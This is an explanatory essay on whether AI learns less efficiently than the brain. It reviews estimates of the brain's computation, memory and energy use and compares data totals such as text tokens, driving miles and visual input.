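# Why AI May Learn Less Efficiently Than Brains, and What Reverse-Engineering Learning Would Take

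## What is the claim, and what does it assume?

A learning algorithm is a procedure by which a system changes itself in response to experience. Brains contain at least one, and so does almost every modern AI system. Some AI researchers think the brain's is much better. They argue that a person learns far more than a machine does from the same amount of experience, even though the machine's hardware is at least as powerful. They attribute this difference to the fact that people developed AI's learning algorithms over a few decades, while evolution developed the brain's over hundreds of millions of years. If they are right, researchers have yet to discover the general principles behind agents (systems that perceive their surroundings and act on them) that learn well, and brains are a natural place to look for those principles.

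### The rule and what it produces

Suppose a program has to estimate how many minutes a car journey will take. It multiplies the distance in kilometres by one number, multiplies the count of traffic lights by another, and adds the results. Those two adjustable numbers are its parameters, and both start at 1. For a journey of 4 kilometres with 2 lights, the program estimates 4 + 2 = 6 minutes. The drive takes 11, so the estimate is 5 minutes short. The learning algorithm now makes a correction, which in this case takes one line:

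new parameter = old parameter + 0.02 × error × input

The distance parameter rises to 1 + 0.02 × 5 × 4 = 1.4, and the traffic-light parameter to 1 + 0.02 × 5 × 2 = 1.2. The program would now estimate 8 minutes for the same journey, so the error has shrunk from 5 minutes to 3. After thousands of journeys, the two parameters will settle close to the values that predict best.

An artificial neural network chains many of these weighted sums together, with a simple non-linear step between them. Most of its parameters affect the answer only through other parameters, so engineers use backpropagation to work out how much each one contributed to the error. A large language model, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, first learns to predict the next token (roughly three quarters of an English word) in a text. Developers then usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers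 or actions, a scoring rule assigns a reward, and the algorithm makes rewarded behaviour more likely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), puts the leading models at roughly five trillion parameters.

The 1.4 came from training, using an update rule that people wrote. The *Supplement to "Why AI alignment could be hard"* makes the same distinction using tic-tac-toe. Its learning algorithm, about the crudest possible, plays every candidate program against every other and keeps the best. That procedure contains no tic-tac-toe strategy, but the program it selects does. So when researchers call AI's algorithms hand-designed, they mean the learning procedure, not the millions of details that training fills in. Over time, training has filled in a larger share of the details. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans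 Moravec (1998) described how early programs for reading printed text relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters, while later ones learned everything of that sort from examples.

### Learning ability and finished skill

Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. By Patel's estimate, a person hears and reads about 200 million tokens of language before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions. The claim is about comparisons like this one, which don't measure how good the finished system is.

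As of December 2026, finished AI systems are clearly strong at some tasks. AFP's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (July 2026) reports that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores for their AI systems at this year's International Mathematical Olympiad. AI agents often complete software jobs that would take a skilled programmer a day or more. But robots lag far behind. Patel's essay points out that a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, whereas by June 2026 millions of hours of recorded demonstrations had not produced AI that could control such machines through complex, open-ended tasks.

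A system can be highly skilled even if it learned inefficiently. No one could live long enough to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer, but a company can train a model that way once and spread the cost over billions of sessions. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, played about 40 million games against itself on the way to superhuman chess, which makes it a slow learner when measured by the experience it needed. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a page from Wellesley College, goes further and treats the capacity to learn as part of intelligence, so that a system without it would be intelligent only in a narrow sense. The claim here requires only the observation that two systems can become equally skilled after very different amounts of experience.

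However, the comparison also depends on what each learner assumes at the start, as the car-journey program shows. If its parameters start at 2 and 1.5 instead of 1 and 1, its first estimate is 11 minutes, which is exactly right. The update rule is the same, but the program needs no correction because it began with better assumptions. Statisticians call what a learner assumes or knows beforehand its prior. The essay *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap 1* (2026) argues that fast learning depends largely on the prior and much less on the algorithm, and that people arrive at most tasks with a rich prior. Some of it comes from within-lifetime learning, meaning whatever one animal learns between birth and death, and the rest comes from evolution. A fair test of two learning algorithms would have to give both the same prior, which almost no everyday comparison does.

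### Six premises

Taken apart, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI hardware matches or exceeds the brain in computing power.
2. AI nevertheless learns less efficiently than people and other animals.
3. The difference lies in the learning algorithm, and not mainly in priors, in the size of the network or in the kind of data.
4. People found AI's learning algorithms by hand, whereas evolution searched for the brain's, and this accounts for the brain's advantage.
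5. General principles lie behind the brain's success, as opposed to a heap of special-purpose tricks.
6. People can recover those principles and put them to work on computers.

The alignment researcher Simon Skade briefly states the first three in *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 0. Overview and Foundations* (2025). Skade writes that the brain's learning algorithm is probably far more efficient than current methods. He also writes that a single H100, a chip common in AI data centres, performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, which may equal or exceed the brain's rate, depending on how one estimates it. Skade adds that the brain is almost certainly nowhere near optimal, so the argument doesn't treat it as an upper limit.

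Most conclusions people draw from this list need only part of it. The conclusion that better learning algorithms exist, for example, requires only the efficiency gap (2) and its diagnosis (3). The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes made this case in a reply to the 2026 essay on priors. Byrnes grants that it is unfair to compare a teenager's thirty hours of driving practice with a self-driving company's entire data set, since the teenager has also lived for some seventeen years. But he argues that no existing general-purpose learning algorithm could drive like a person after the equivalent of eighteen years of virtual worlds, videos and books, followed by thirty hours at the wheel. The essay's author partly agreed that some ideas are missing, but thought it somewhat more likely than not that a much larger version of a known method could learn to drive from about two years of varied real driving.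 The two sides therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest, and nobody has run the experiment.

If the hardware premise (1) also holds, a breakthrough could come during a hardware overhang. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines this as a situation in which enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Anders Sandberg's summary of a talk with Carl Shulman, concludes that a late breakthrough would be sharp. They argued that if hardware holds AI back, the first human-level system will use nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, and further growth has to wait for more chips. If ideas hold it back, chips keep improving in the meantime, and the eventual discoverer can run many copies, or very fast ones, at once.

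The data gap does not by itself imply an overhang, however, because sample efficiency measures data and an overhang concerns computation. A learner could need little data but a lot of computation, for instance if it replayed each experience thousands of times. According to the 2026 essay, most remedies for the data gap will probably use more computation than today's systems do. Byrnes expects far less, but says in the same exchange that he bases this mainly on estimates of how much computing the brain does, and only secondarily on sample efficiency. The case for an overhang therefore depends mostly on the hardware premise and on an assumption about how much computation the missing algorithm would need.

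The premise about origins (4) offers a cause for the gap, but by itself it is weak evidence that the gap exists. Machines designed by hand can outperform brains, as a pocket calculator does at multiplication. To be convincing, the premise needs a reason why learning algorithms in particular should be easy for a blind search to find and hard for engineers to think of. It is the basis for recommending that researchers stop writing learning algorithms themselves and build automatic searches for them.

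Reverse-engineering needs something to recover and a way to recover it (5 and 6), and one can exist without the other. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* (2015), John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, urged researchers to characterise the brain's evolved programs, but he also described the brain as packed with powerful "tricks, hacks, and heuristics". If he is right, people can still learn from the brain, but only one trick at a time. Jacob Cannell disagrees in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, which traces the idea of a single general learning algorithm to the neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle's finding that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, has a simple and uniform structure. If Cannell is right, one discovery might be enough. Recovering the principles also doesn't require a full account of the brain. In *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than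 understanding the brain*, Byrnes proposes copying its high-level algorithms and ignoring details such as the electrical spikes neurons use to signal.

### Where the argument comes from

Parts of this claim are as old as the field. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it, in the hope that a child's brain held "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". John McCarthy supplied the premise about hardware. His former student Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recalls that in the 1970s McCarthy thought existing computers were already sufficient and the field lacked only some theoretical breakthroughs. McCarthy still thought so three decades later. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, McCarthy (2007) wrote that whenever a computer needs a great deal of computation to do as well as a person, its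 designers have failed to understand the mechanisms the task requires. McCarthy thus attributes the efficiency gap to the algorithm without considering priors.

Moravec thought McCarthy was badly wrong. The mainframe he used could not manage even simple stereo vision in real time, and by 1974 he had estimated that the brain performed about a trillion operations per second, while AI researchers' computers performed about a million. His 1998 paper argued that AI improves as fast as researchers get faster machines, and forecast that cheap hardware would match the brain in the 2020s. Progress since then supports Moravec more than McCarthy, as the great advances came with enormous increases in computing power. It doesn't quite refute McCarthy, because nobody knows what a 1970s computer could have done with a better program.

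In 2019 the computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed "AI-generating algorithms", automatic searches that would produce the learning algorithms people had been writing by hand. Two years later, in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, Byrnes argued from four assumptions that he did not fully endorse: that a learning algorithm is the "secret sauce" of human intelligence, that it differs fundamentally from deep neural networks, that people could understand it although nobody yet does, and that they eventually will. If these hold, Byrnes argued, industrial-scale systems could plausibly (with a probability above about 25%) follow within ten years of the discovery, with a full training run costing under $10 million.

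The blogger lsusr dropped the conditional. *[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang* (2021), written partly in response to Byrnes, sets out five predictions:

- Neural networks of the current kind will not outdo people in every domain, robotics aside, however much data and size their makers add.
- The brain uses a radically different core learning algorithm, which gains more from additional data.
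- A handful of scientific papers could set that algorithm out.
- Within ten years of its publication, it will run at scale on silicon.
- Within ten years after that, a venture-backed startup will be able to afford a version that outstrips the smartest person alive.

Readers first objected to the title. Byrnes had used "hardware overhang" for hardware that is ahead of algorithms, so "algorithmic overhang" ought to mean the reverse, and the older term had been in use for more than a decade. A reply, evidently from lsusr, accepted the point and settled on "hardware-ahead-of-algorithms overhang". One commenter objected to the substance, giving the first three predictions probabilities of 95%, 60% and 75% but putting the last two far below 5% and 1%, because a neuron has thousands of connections and a transistor perhaps ten. Someone can therefore believe that a better algorithm exists and can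 be discovered, yet deny that the hardware for it exists.

*[Prediction] We are in an Algorithmic Overhang, Part 2* gives the reasoning, which works by elimination. Four things might be holding back superintelligence: data, hardware, the difficulty of writing the software, or missing theory. lsusr rules out data because the internet holds more of it than a human genome and one person's experience combined, and hardware because more of it would not lift existing algorithms to human level. lsusr also rules out the difficulty of writing the software, because the core algorithm is probably short, a view lsusr calls "just gut instinct". That leaves missing theory, since nobody knows how mammalian brains work.

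The weak step in the argument is the one about hardware. An overhang requires that present computers be enough for a better algorithm, and this would not follow even if larger computers could not rescue present algorithms. The elimination also assumes that there is only one obstacle. A commenter replied that more hardware with existing algorithms might be enough, and so might better algorithms on existing hardware. Neural networks could then surpass people at everything through sheer volume of training even if the brain had the better learning algorithm, so the first two predictions need to be judged separately.

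Byrnes returned to the subject in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), now arguing outright that there is an undiscovered "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack. To the objection that somebody would have found it by now, Byrnes replied that the Riemann hypothesis remained unsolved despite a million-dollar prize, yet its proof might still turn out to be elegant. Byrnes also expects language models to help researchers find their replacement only in the way that earlier research tools such as software libraries and search engines did.

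## Is AI hardware already more powerful than the brain?

One H100 performs at least a thousand times as many operations per second as Moravec estimated for the brain in the 1970s. But his estimate was rough, and operations per second are only one measure of a computer's power.

Most people who argue about this question today start from *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher by training who was then working for the funder Open Philanthropy. It asks how many FLOP/s (arithmetic operations per second) a computer would need to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can, given the right software. In a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, Carlsmith compares the problem to building a brick bridge when the only existing bridge is made of steel. An engineer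 can work out a number of bricks that would carry the same load, even though it makes little sense to ask how many bricks the steel bridge is "equivalent" to, and a cleverer design might need far fewer. Carlsmith's estimates are likewise meant to be large enough, and the true minimum could be much lower.

### Four ways to estimate the brain's speed

Carlsmith gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to imitate the signals that brain cells send one another. A neuron sends an electrical pulse, called a spike, down a branching fibre, and each branch ends at a synapse, a junction with another neuron. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons and between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses. Carlsmith thinks the average neuron spikes between once every ten seconds and once a second, so the brain's synapses receive a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spikes per second. The simplest models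 need about one operation each time a spike reaches a synapse. Carlsmith allows up to 100 in case synapses are more complicated, which gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith gets the same range by allowing between 100 and a million FLOP/s per neuron to compute whether it fires.

The weakest assumption is that models this simple leave out nothing important. Nobody can check this, because neuroscientists cannot yet reliably measure how a neuron turns inputs into outputs while an animal is behaving. The amount of computation needed for learning is especially uncertain, which is a problem for an argument about learning algorithms. Carlsmith suspects that learning takes less computation than ordinary signalling, partly because the changes involved are slow.

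The functional method estimates how much computation a computer needs to do the job of one part of the brain, then scales that up to the whole brain. Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, and estimated that this takes 10⁹ calculations per second. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times larger, depending on whether one compares weight, neurons, synapses or energy use, so it would need 10¹² to 10¹⁵ calculations per second. But the retina does more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and adapting to changes in light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which implies 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

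Carlsmith also estimates the brain's computation from the visual cortex. An efficient image classifier that labels ten pictures a second, about as many as a person can recognise, needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. If fully human-level recognition takes a hundred times more computation and uses 1% of the visual cortex, or between 0.01% and 0.1% of the brain, then the whole brain would need 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Other guesses give results from 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷. Carlsmith describes both the hundredfold increase and the 1% share as "very made-up".

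Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, and ordinary computer arithmetic erases bits. An ideal computer running on the brain's 20 watts could therefore perform at most about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Treating this figure as an upper limit for the brain assumes that the brain's computation also erases bits, although in theory a machine can carry out very complicated computations while erasing hardly any. Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted were nonetheless confident that the brain's real requirement is far below this limit.

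The communication method estimates the brain's computing power from how fast it moves information around. Paul Christiano, then an adviser to Open Philanthropy, judged that the brain moves information no better than a V100, a data-centre chip of the time, which suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less. AI Impacts counted each spike crossing a synapse as one step through a network, then multiplied the brain's steps per second by the ratio of arithmetic to such steps in eight supercomputers, which gave 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Brains may not balance communication and arithmetic the way supercomputers do, and Carlsmith did not vet either estimate.

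Overall, Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for the task, and gives less than a 10% chance that it needs more than 10²¹. The overlap between the estimates is weaker support than it looks, because the mechanistic range and AI Impacts' figure both depend on the same counts of synapses and spikes. Carlsmith spoke to more than 30 experts, and warns that the way they were chosen probably favoured people who expect low requirements.

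### A lifetime of computation

Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s performs 10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations by age thirty. Those operations cover both running the brain and training it. In AI, the two are separate, and training usually takes far more computation than running the model once. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that needs 10¹⁰ operations to label one picture and needed 10¹⁹ to train. A human lifetime is therefore most naturally compared with a training run.

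One H100 roughly matches the central estimate for the brain. Skade gives a higher speed for the chip, but this falls to about 10¹⁵ operations per second if the chip stores each number more precisely. The V100, which Carlsmith used for comparison in 2020, reached only a tenth of the estimate. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, according to *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry. At full speed, it could perform a brain's lifetime total of 10²⁴ operations in about eleven minutes.

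The largest training run that Epoch AI has estimated is that of Grok 4, a model released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, or 500 lifetimes. Epoch labels this estimate speculative, along with its estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations (66 lifetimes) for OpenAI's GPT-5, and has no figure for most of the leading models of 2026. Training computation at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, so this year's largest runs have probably passed Grok 4's. Epoch is more confident about some models whose developers publish their parameters. It estimates that training DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model from April 2026, took 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, or about ten lifetimes.

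The comparison changes a great deal with the estimate of the brain. Counting an H100 at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s:

| Computing speed the brain requires (FLOP/s) | Operations in 30 years | H100s needed to keep pace | Grok 4's training, in lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² | one hundredth of a chip | 50,000 |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 1 | 500 |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | 100 | 5 |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | 1,000,000 | 0.0005 |

Across the mechanistic range, the largest training runs already use more arithmetic than a person's brain does in thirty years. Only the extreme estimate in the last row puts the brain ahead, and even then Colossus 2 could keep pace with one brain in real time. The lifetime figure leaves out whatever evolution contributed before birth, so the surplus doesn't by itself show that AI's learning algorithms waste computation. But it does make it hard to argue that AI falls short of human learning because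 it has too little computation.

### Is a synapse worth a parameter?

The human brain has an estimated fifteen to thirty times as many adjustable connections as the largest AI models. A common estimate for the brain is about 150 trillion synapses. Patel put the leading models at roughly five trillion parameters, and the 2026 essay on priors assumes ten trillion for one of the largest. Larger networks also tend to need less data, so the brain's extra connections may help it learn more efficiently as well as store more.

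But this ratio equates one synapse with one parameter, and a synapse may do more than a parameter does. David Beniaguev and colleagues (2021) trained artificial neural networks to imitate a detailed computer simulation of a single pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell in the cortex. A good imitation took a network of 5 to 8 layers rather than a single weighted sum. If every neuron in the brain needed an imitation this elaborate, Carlsmith estimates that the whole brain would require about 10²¹ FLOP/s, a million times the central estimate.

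There are good reasons not to multiply so directly. Beniaguev's team did not test the reverse, so nobody knows how many biological neurons it would take to imitate a small artificial network. One network could perhaps replace a thousand neurons with less computation than a thousand separate networks would need. Much of the detail in a neuron's behavior may also be unnecessary for what the brain computes. Byrnes points out that engineers describe a real transistor with a physics model of 22 parameters, although in a computer it only needs to be on or off.

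*Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (Byrnes, 2023) gives the example of the Super Nintendo, a game console that ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer struggled to reproduce its behaviour perfectly on a 3-gigahertz PC, which is a thousand times faster. Yet in the 1990s people played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs, using software that imitated the console less exactly. Copying every detail took a processor over a hundred times faster than copying only what mattered to the player. Nobody yet knows which details of the brain matter, so it is hard to say how much computing power imitating it would take.

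A synapse could also be worth less than a parameter. A typical vision network learns one edge detector and applies it across the whole image. The visual cortex consists of many small patches, each responding to its own part of the scene, and Byrnes thinks each patch has to learn to detect edges separately. Thousands of synapses may then hold the same information as one shared parameter in the artificial network. The factor of fifteen to thirty could therefore be much too high or much too low.

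### Memory and energy

Carlsmith's estimates make the large assumption that the computer has enough memory and can access it quickly. Carlsmith mentions that Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, did not have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the strengths of the simulated synapses, and had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

*More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025), a review of brain-inspired computing, estimates that the brain's synapses can store 59 to 590 terabytes. This assumes 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses at 4.7 bits each, a figure based on how many distinguishable strengths a synapse can take. Of the 170 AI chips in the review, the one with the most memory holds 288 gigabytes, about 200 to 2,000 times less. A data centre the size of Colossus 2 has far more than 2,000 chips, so the shortfall applies to single chips and not to the industry.

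A single H100 might handle the arithmetic, but memory would require more chips. Suppose a machine stores one byte for each of 150 trillion synapses and reads that byte whenever a spike arrives. At 80 gigabytes per chip, storing the bytes takes nearly 1,900 H100s. On Carlsmith's count of spikes, the machine must also read between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ bytes per second. An H100 reads about 3.3 × 10¹² bytes per second, so reading at that rate takes between 3 and 300 chips.

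The imbalance arises because most of a chip's memory is separate from its arithmetic units. In the time an H100 takes to fetch one byte, it could perform about 300 operations. Engineers compensate by batching requests, so that the chip fetches a parameter once and uses it for many users before fetching the next. A brain stores each connection's strength where it is used, and responds quickly with only one "user". Epoch AI notes that memory bandwidth, rather than arithmetic, often limits how fast AI models run. In November 2026 Epoch introduced an index that rates chips on memory and communication as well as FLOP/s.

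Energy efficiency is the brain's best-known advantage, though its size depends on what one measures. The brain runs on about 20 watts and an H100 on several hundred. Counting one spike at one synapse as an operation, Olin-Ammentorp estimates that the brain performs 3.5 to 35 trillion operations per second per watt. Most of the 170 chips fall below that range, although some that use very low-precision numbers reach it. According to the review, the gap could close within a decade.

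The twelve language models Olin-Ammentorp examined already use less energy per word than the human brain, which runs on 20 watts and so uses 6 joules per word when a person speaks 200 words a minute. This comparison favors the models because it counts all of the brain's energy use as conversation, including what goes to vision and keeping the body alive. It also depends on batching, which means processing many requests at once.

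The brain uses far less energy to learn than AI systems do. Olin-Ammentorp estimates that training a model with 10 billion parameters takes as much energy as a human body uses in 25 years, and that the largest models in the comparison needed billions of watt-hours, at least 45 times that amount. But training energy depends on the learning algorithm and the amount of data as well as the chips. Counting it as a hardware deficit would assume that hardware explains the gap, which is the question the rest of the argument is about. Energy per operation is a fairer test of hardware, and by that measure the brain's lead is much smaller.

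### Could one gaming card be enough?

Byrnes thinks that even 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is too high. In the 2023 post, Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one high-end gaming PC, with an Nvidia RTX 4090 graphics card, could run artificial general intelligence (AGI) at human speed. AGI here means a system that can do original science at the level of the mathematician John von Neumann. The estimate allows researchers about three years to refine the algorithm after it becomes widely known. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes says one consumer gaming card would also be enough to train such a system from scratch. If so, governments could not control the technology by watching data centres. Forecasters who had answered a related question on the prediction site Metaculus by early 2023 gave a median of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, several thousand times what the card can do.

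To estimate how much arithmetic the brain does, Byrnes starts from Carlsmith's mechanistic method and takes the low end at each step. Byrnes thinks 10¹⁴ synapses is a much better figure than 10¹⁵, prefers the lower firing rate, and allows one operation per spike where Carlsmith allows up to 100. That gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, close to the 8.3 × 10¹³ an RTX 4090 performs. Byrnes expects the requirement to fall by perhaps another factor of 100, because programmers who understood the brain's algorithm could write it directly for a chip without simulating neurons. Byrnes offers analogies for this reduction but admits to stating its size "without justification".

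Byrnes's claim about memory is bolder. He guesses that about a tenth of the cortex stores the kind of knowledge a language model has, and that this knowledge would compress to around 10 billion bits. The whole cortex would then store about 10 gigabytes, or a thousandth of a bit per synapse, nearly 5,000 times less than Olin-Ammentorp's figure. An RTX 4090 could read all 10 gigabytes a hundred times a second.

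Byrnes observes that bringing up a child to be a competent 20-year-old engineer takes only about 20 times as much brain computation as a year of the engineer's work. For today's AI, the writer Holden Karnofsky put the corresponding ratio at several hundred million. By the human ratio, training would take about twenty years on the card if it only just keeps up with a brain. Training on one card is practical only if the further factor of 100 is real, which would cut the time to a few months.

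In 2024 Byrnes added two corrections. The first raised the limit on stored information to about 100 gigabytes, several times the card's memory, to account for people with extraordinary memories such as Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised at least 9,000 books nearly word for word. The second distinguished the information a system has stored from its capacity to store more. Spare capacity may be important for learning, because a learner can use it to keep track of many unlikely hypotheses until the evidence favours one. Byrnes stood by the headline probabilities, but both corrections weaken the case for a single card. The point about capacity weakens it most for training, since a finished system could discard the hypotheses that a learner still needs.

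The 2026 essay on priors replied in June that training an AGI probably takes more than 1,000 times the computation the best consumer card offers. It expects most remedies for the data gap to need extra computation, and it argues that the most data-efficient methods known so far work in small, closed environments, such as video games, that are far simpler than the real world. It has much less confidence that running a finished system would need more than a consumer card, and says one might be enough.

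Cannell had also estimated that training would take about 1,000 cards, because of memory rather than arithmetic. Byrnes's own list of ways the single-card estimate could be wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more starts with researchers missing one of the brain's important principles and making up for it with brute force. The reply's estimate in effect allows for something similar, since it extrapolates from known methods, while Byrnes is estimating the computing power needed for an algorithm that nobody has found. No measurement of hardware can decide between the two estimates. The evidence does favour the reply on one point, because a single card is enough only if a series of low guesses about arithmetic and memory are all right, and some of them have little support.

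### Verdict on the hardware premise

Measured by arithmetic speed, AI hardware is probably already more powerful than the brain. A single H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that this is enough for the tasks the brain performs. The largest data centre can perform about 10²¹ FLOP/s, and Carlsmith gives less than a one in ten chance that those tasks need more.

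If every synapse counts, a single chip falls short of the brain's memory by a factor of hundreds or more, but a data centre does not. If Byrnes is right that synapses store very little, a few chips might be enough. AI hardware still uses more energy per operation than the brain, which makes an AI system more expensive and harder to fit inside a robot but doesn't prevent anyone from building one in a data centre.

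The premise that AI hardware is already more powerful than the brain is therefore much safer for data centres than for individual chips. It still supports a hardware overhang, because if someone finds the algorithm and it needs no more computation than a brain does, several companies already own enough computing power to run a great many systems at the central estimate of the brain's speed. It gives little reason to think that a hobbyist could do the same.

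## How much more data do machines need than people?

To show that a better learning algorithm exists, we need evidence that people learn more than machines do from the same experience. The speed of chips is not evidence of this. The usual comparison is between totals, such as how much text a model trains on and how much language a person encounters. These totals differ by factors of thousands to millions, but they measure sample efficiency poorly. When experiments give a machine and a living learner roughly the same experience, the gaps are smaller and depend heavily on the skill being learned.

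### Counting words

Patel's figure of 200 million tokens for a person, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, assumes about 2,000 words of listening and reading an hour. Someone awake for 16 hours a day spends about 105,000 hours awake by age 18, which gives

2,000 words × 105,000 hours = 210 million words

(At three quarters of a word per token, that would be 280 million tokens, but the difference is too small to matter here.) Training on 10 trillion tokens therefore gives a model 50,000 times as much text as a young adult has read, and training on 100 trillion gives it 500,000 times as much.

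Some developers publish the number of tokens they train on. The 2026 essay on priors lists 14.8 trillion for DeepSeek-V3, 15 trillion for Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. These are 74,000 to 200,000 times Patel's figure for a person. Estimates for people are less certain. The essay extrapolates from a study of young children to tens of millions of words by age 12, while Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, put the total at about 50 million by age five. This difference hardly affects the comparison, because the ratio between machines and people is around 100,000.

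A bigger problem is that the two learners finish at different levels, whereas a fair test of sample efficiency would compare them at the same one. A leading model knows far more facts than any 18-year-old, and some of its extra reading went into that breadth. But Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in November 2025 that a 15-year-old knows much less than a model but knows it "much more deeply", and avoids mistakes that models make (*We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*). Nobody knows how much a person would have to read to match a model's breadth, or how much a model would need to match a teenager's depth. The ratio of 100,000 therefore compares only how much data each takes in, and doesn't show that machines learn 100,000 times less efficiently.

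### Driving a car and steering a robot

Patel estimates that a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. At an average of 30 miles per hour, the teenager would cover 600 miles in that time. According to the 2026 essay, Waymo's driverless cars have driven about 200 million miles, and Tesla's customers have covered 10 billion while supervising its self-driving software. That is over 300,000 times the teenager's distance for Waymo and nearly 17 million times for Tesla.

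Patel accepts that the teenager's earlier life should count too, but argues that sixteen years of physical experience still leave a gap of at least 1,000 to 10,000 times. Tesla's figures are consistent with this. Sixteen years contain about 93,000 waking hours, whereas driving 10 billion miles at 30 miles per hour takes 330 million hours, about 3,600 times as long. At the same speed, Waymo's 200 million miles take 6.7 million hours, only about 70 times as long, although Waymo also trains its software on billions of simulated miles.

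Waymo's ratio is thus either 300,000 or 70, depending on what counts as practice. Mileage is also a rough measure of training data, because it includes long uneventful stretches and every mile the cars drove after the software already worked.

Remote control of a robot is a cleaner comparison in one respect, because the person and the AI control the same joints and motors. A person can learn to steer an unfamiliar arm within hours, while AI still fails at complex tasks after millions of hours of demonstrations, and the robot's body can't explain that difference. But the person has spent decades using their own hands and may have inherited some of the skill. Sutskever thinks evolution has given people a great deal for vision and movement. We also can't calculate how many times more data AI needs, because no amount collected so far has brought it up to the person's level.

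### Counting what the eyes take in

A child learns from much more than words. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of neural networks, estimated in a 2024 lecture how much data reaches a child's brain through the eyes. LeCun assumed 2 million optic-nerve fibres, each carrying 80 bits per second, and 16,000 waking hours by age four:

2 × 10⁶ fibres × 80 bits per second × 5.8 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 9 × 10¹⁵ bits

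A text corpus of 10¹³ tokens, stored at 16 bits each, is 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits. By this count, a four-year-old has taken in 57 times as much data as a language model trained on that corpus.

The 2026 essay corrects the estimate and extends it to age 12. The largest correction concerns the fibres. Measurements of guinea-pig retinas by Koch and colleagues (2006) imply that each fibre carries about 10 bits of information per second, not 80. The essay also counts the second eye as adding only 20%, since both eyes see much the same scene. The calculation becomes

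10⁶ fibres × 10 bits per second × 1.2 = 1.2 × 10⁷ bits per second

1.2 × 10⁷ bits per second × 2 × 10⁸ waking seconds = 2.4 × 10¹⁵ bits

For text, the essay uses a larger corpus of 4 × 10¹³ tokens and counts about 4 bits of information per token, because much of any text is predictable from what comes before. That makes 1.6 × 10¹⁴ bits, so the child's eyes have delivered about 15 times as much information as the corpus contains. If each token counts at its full 16 bits of storage, the ratio drops to about 4. The other senses might double the child's total. By any of these estimates, the child has received more information than the model, which reverses the data gap.

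Patel also counted the senses and reached almost the opposite result, estimating that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, far fewer than the trillions that models train on. Patel doesn't show the calculation. A hundred billion tokens spread over 105,000 waking hours is about 260 per second, compared with 3 million per second for the corrected retinal figure at 4 bits per token. The retinal figure measures the signal on the nerve, while Patel's is closer to what would remain if a model compressed each scene into a short description.

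One objection to the whole exercise is that sensory input is highly compressible. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on the differences between brains and artificial networks, calls the raw sensory bitrate "meaningless" because most of the input is predictable, as when someone sits in a room looking at a screen. It says attempts to measure the information in pictures and sound usually arrive at the equivalent of a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. The 2026 essay partly concedes this. Its figure accounts for compression by the retina, but not for a child seeing the same bedroom every day for years.

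The other objection rests on people who lack one or more senses. Byrnes recalls, without having checked, that vision makes up more than 99% of the data reaching the brain, and vision and hearing together more than 99.5%. Yet he thinks people blind from birth, and people who are both deaf and blind, are basically as capable as anyone else except at tasks that directly require the missing sense. If vision is 99% of the total, a blind child receives about 2.4 × 10¹³ bits by age 12, a seventh of the text corpus. Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading learn language from far fewer than 200 million tokens.

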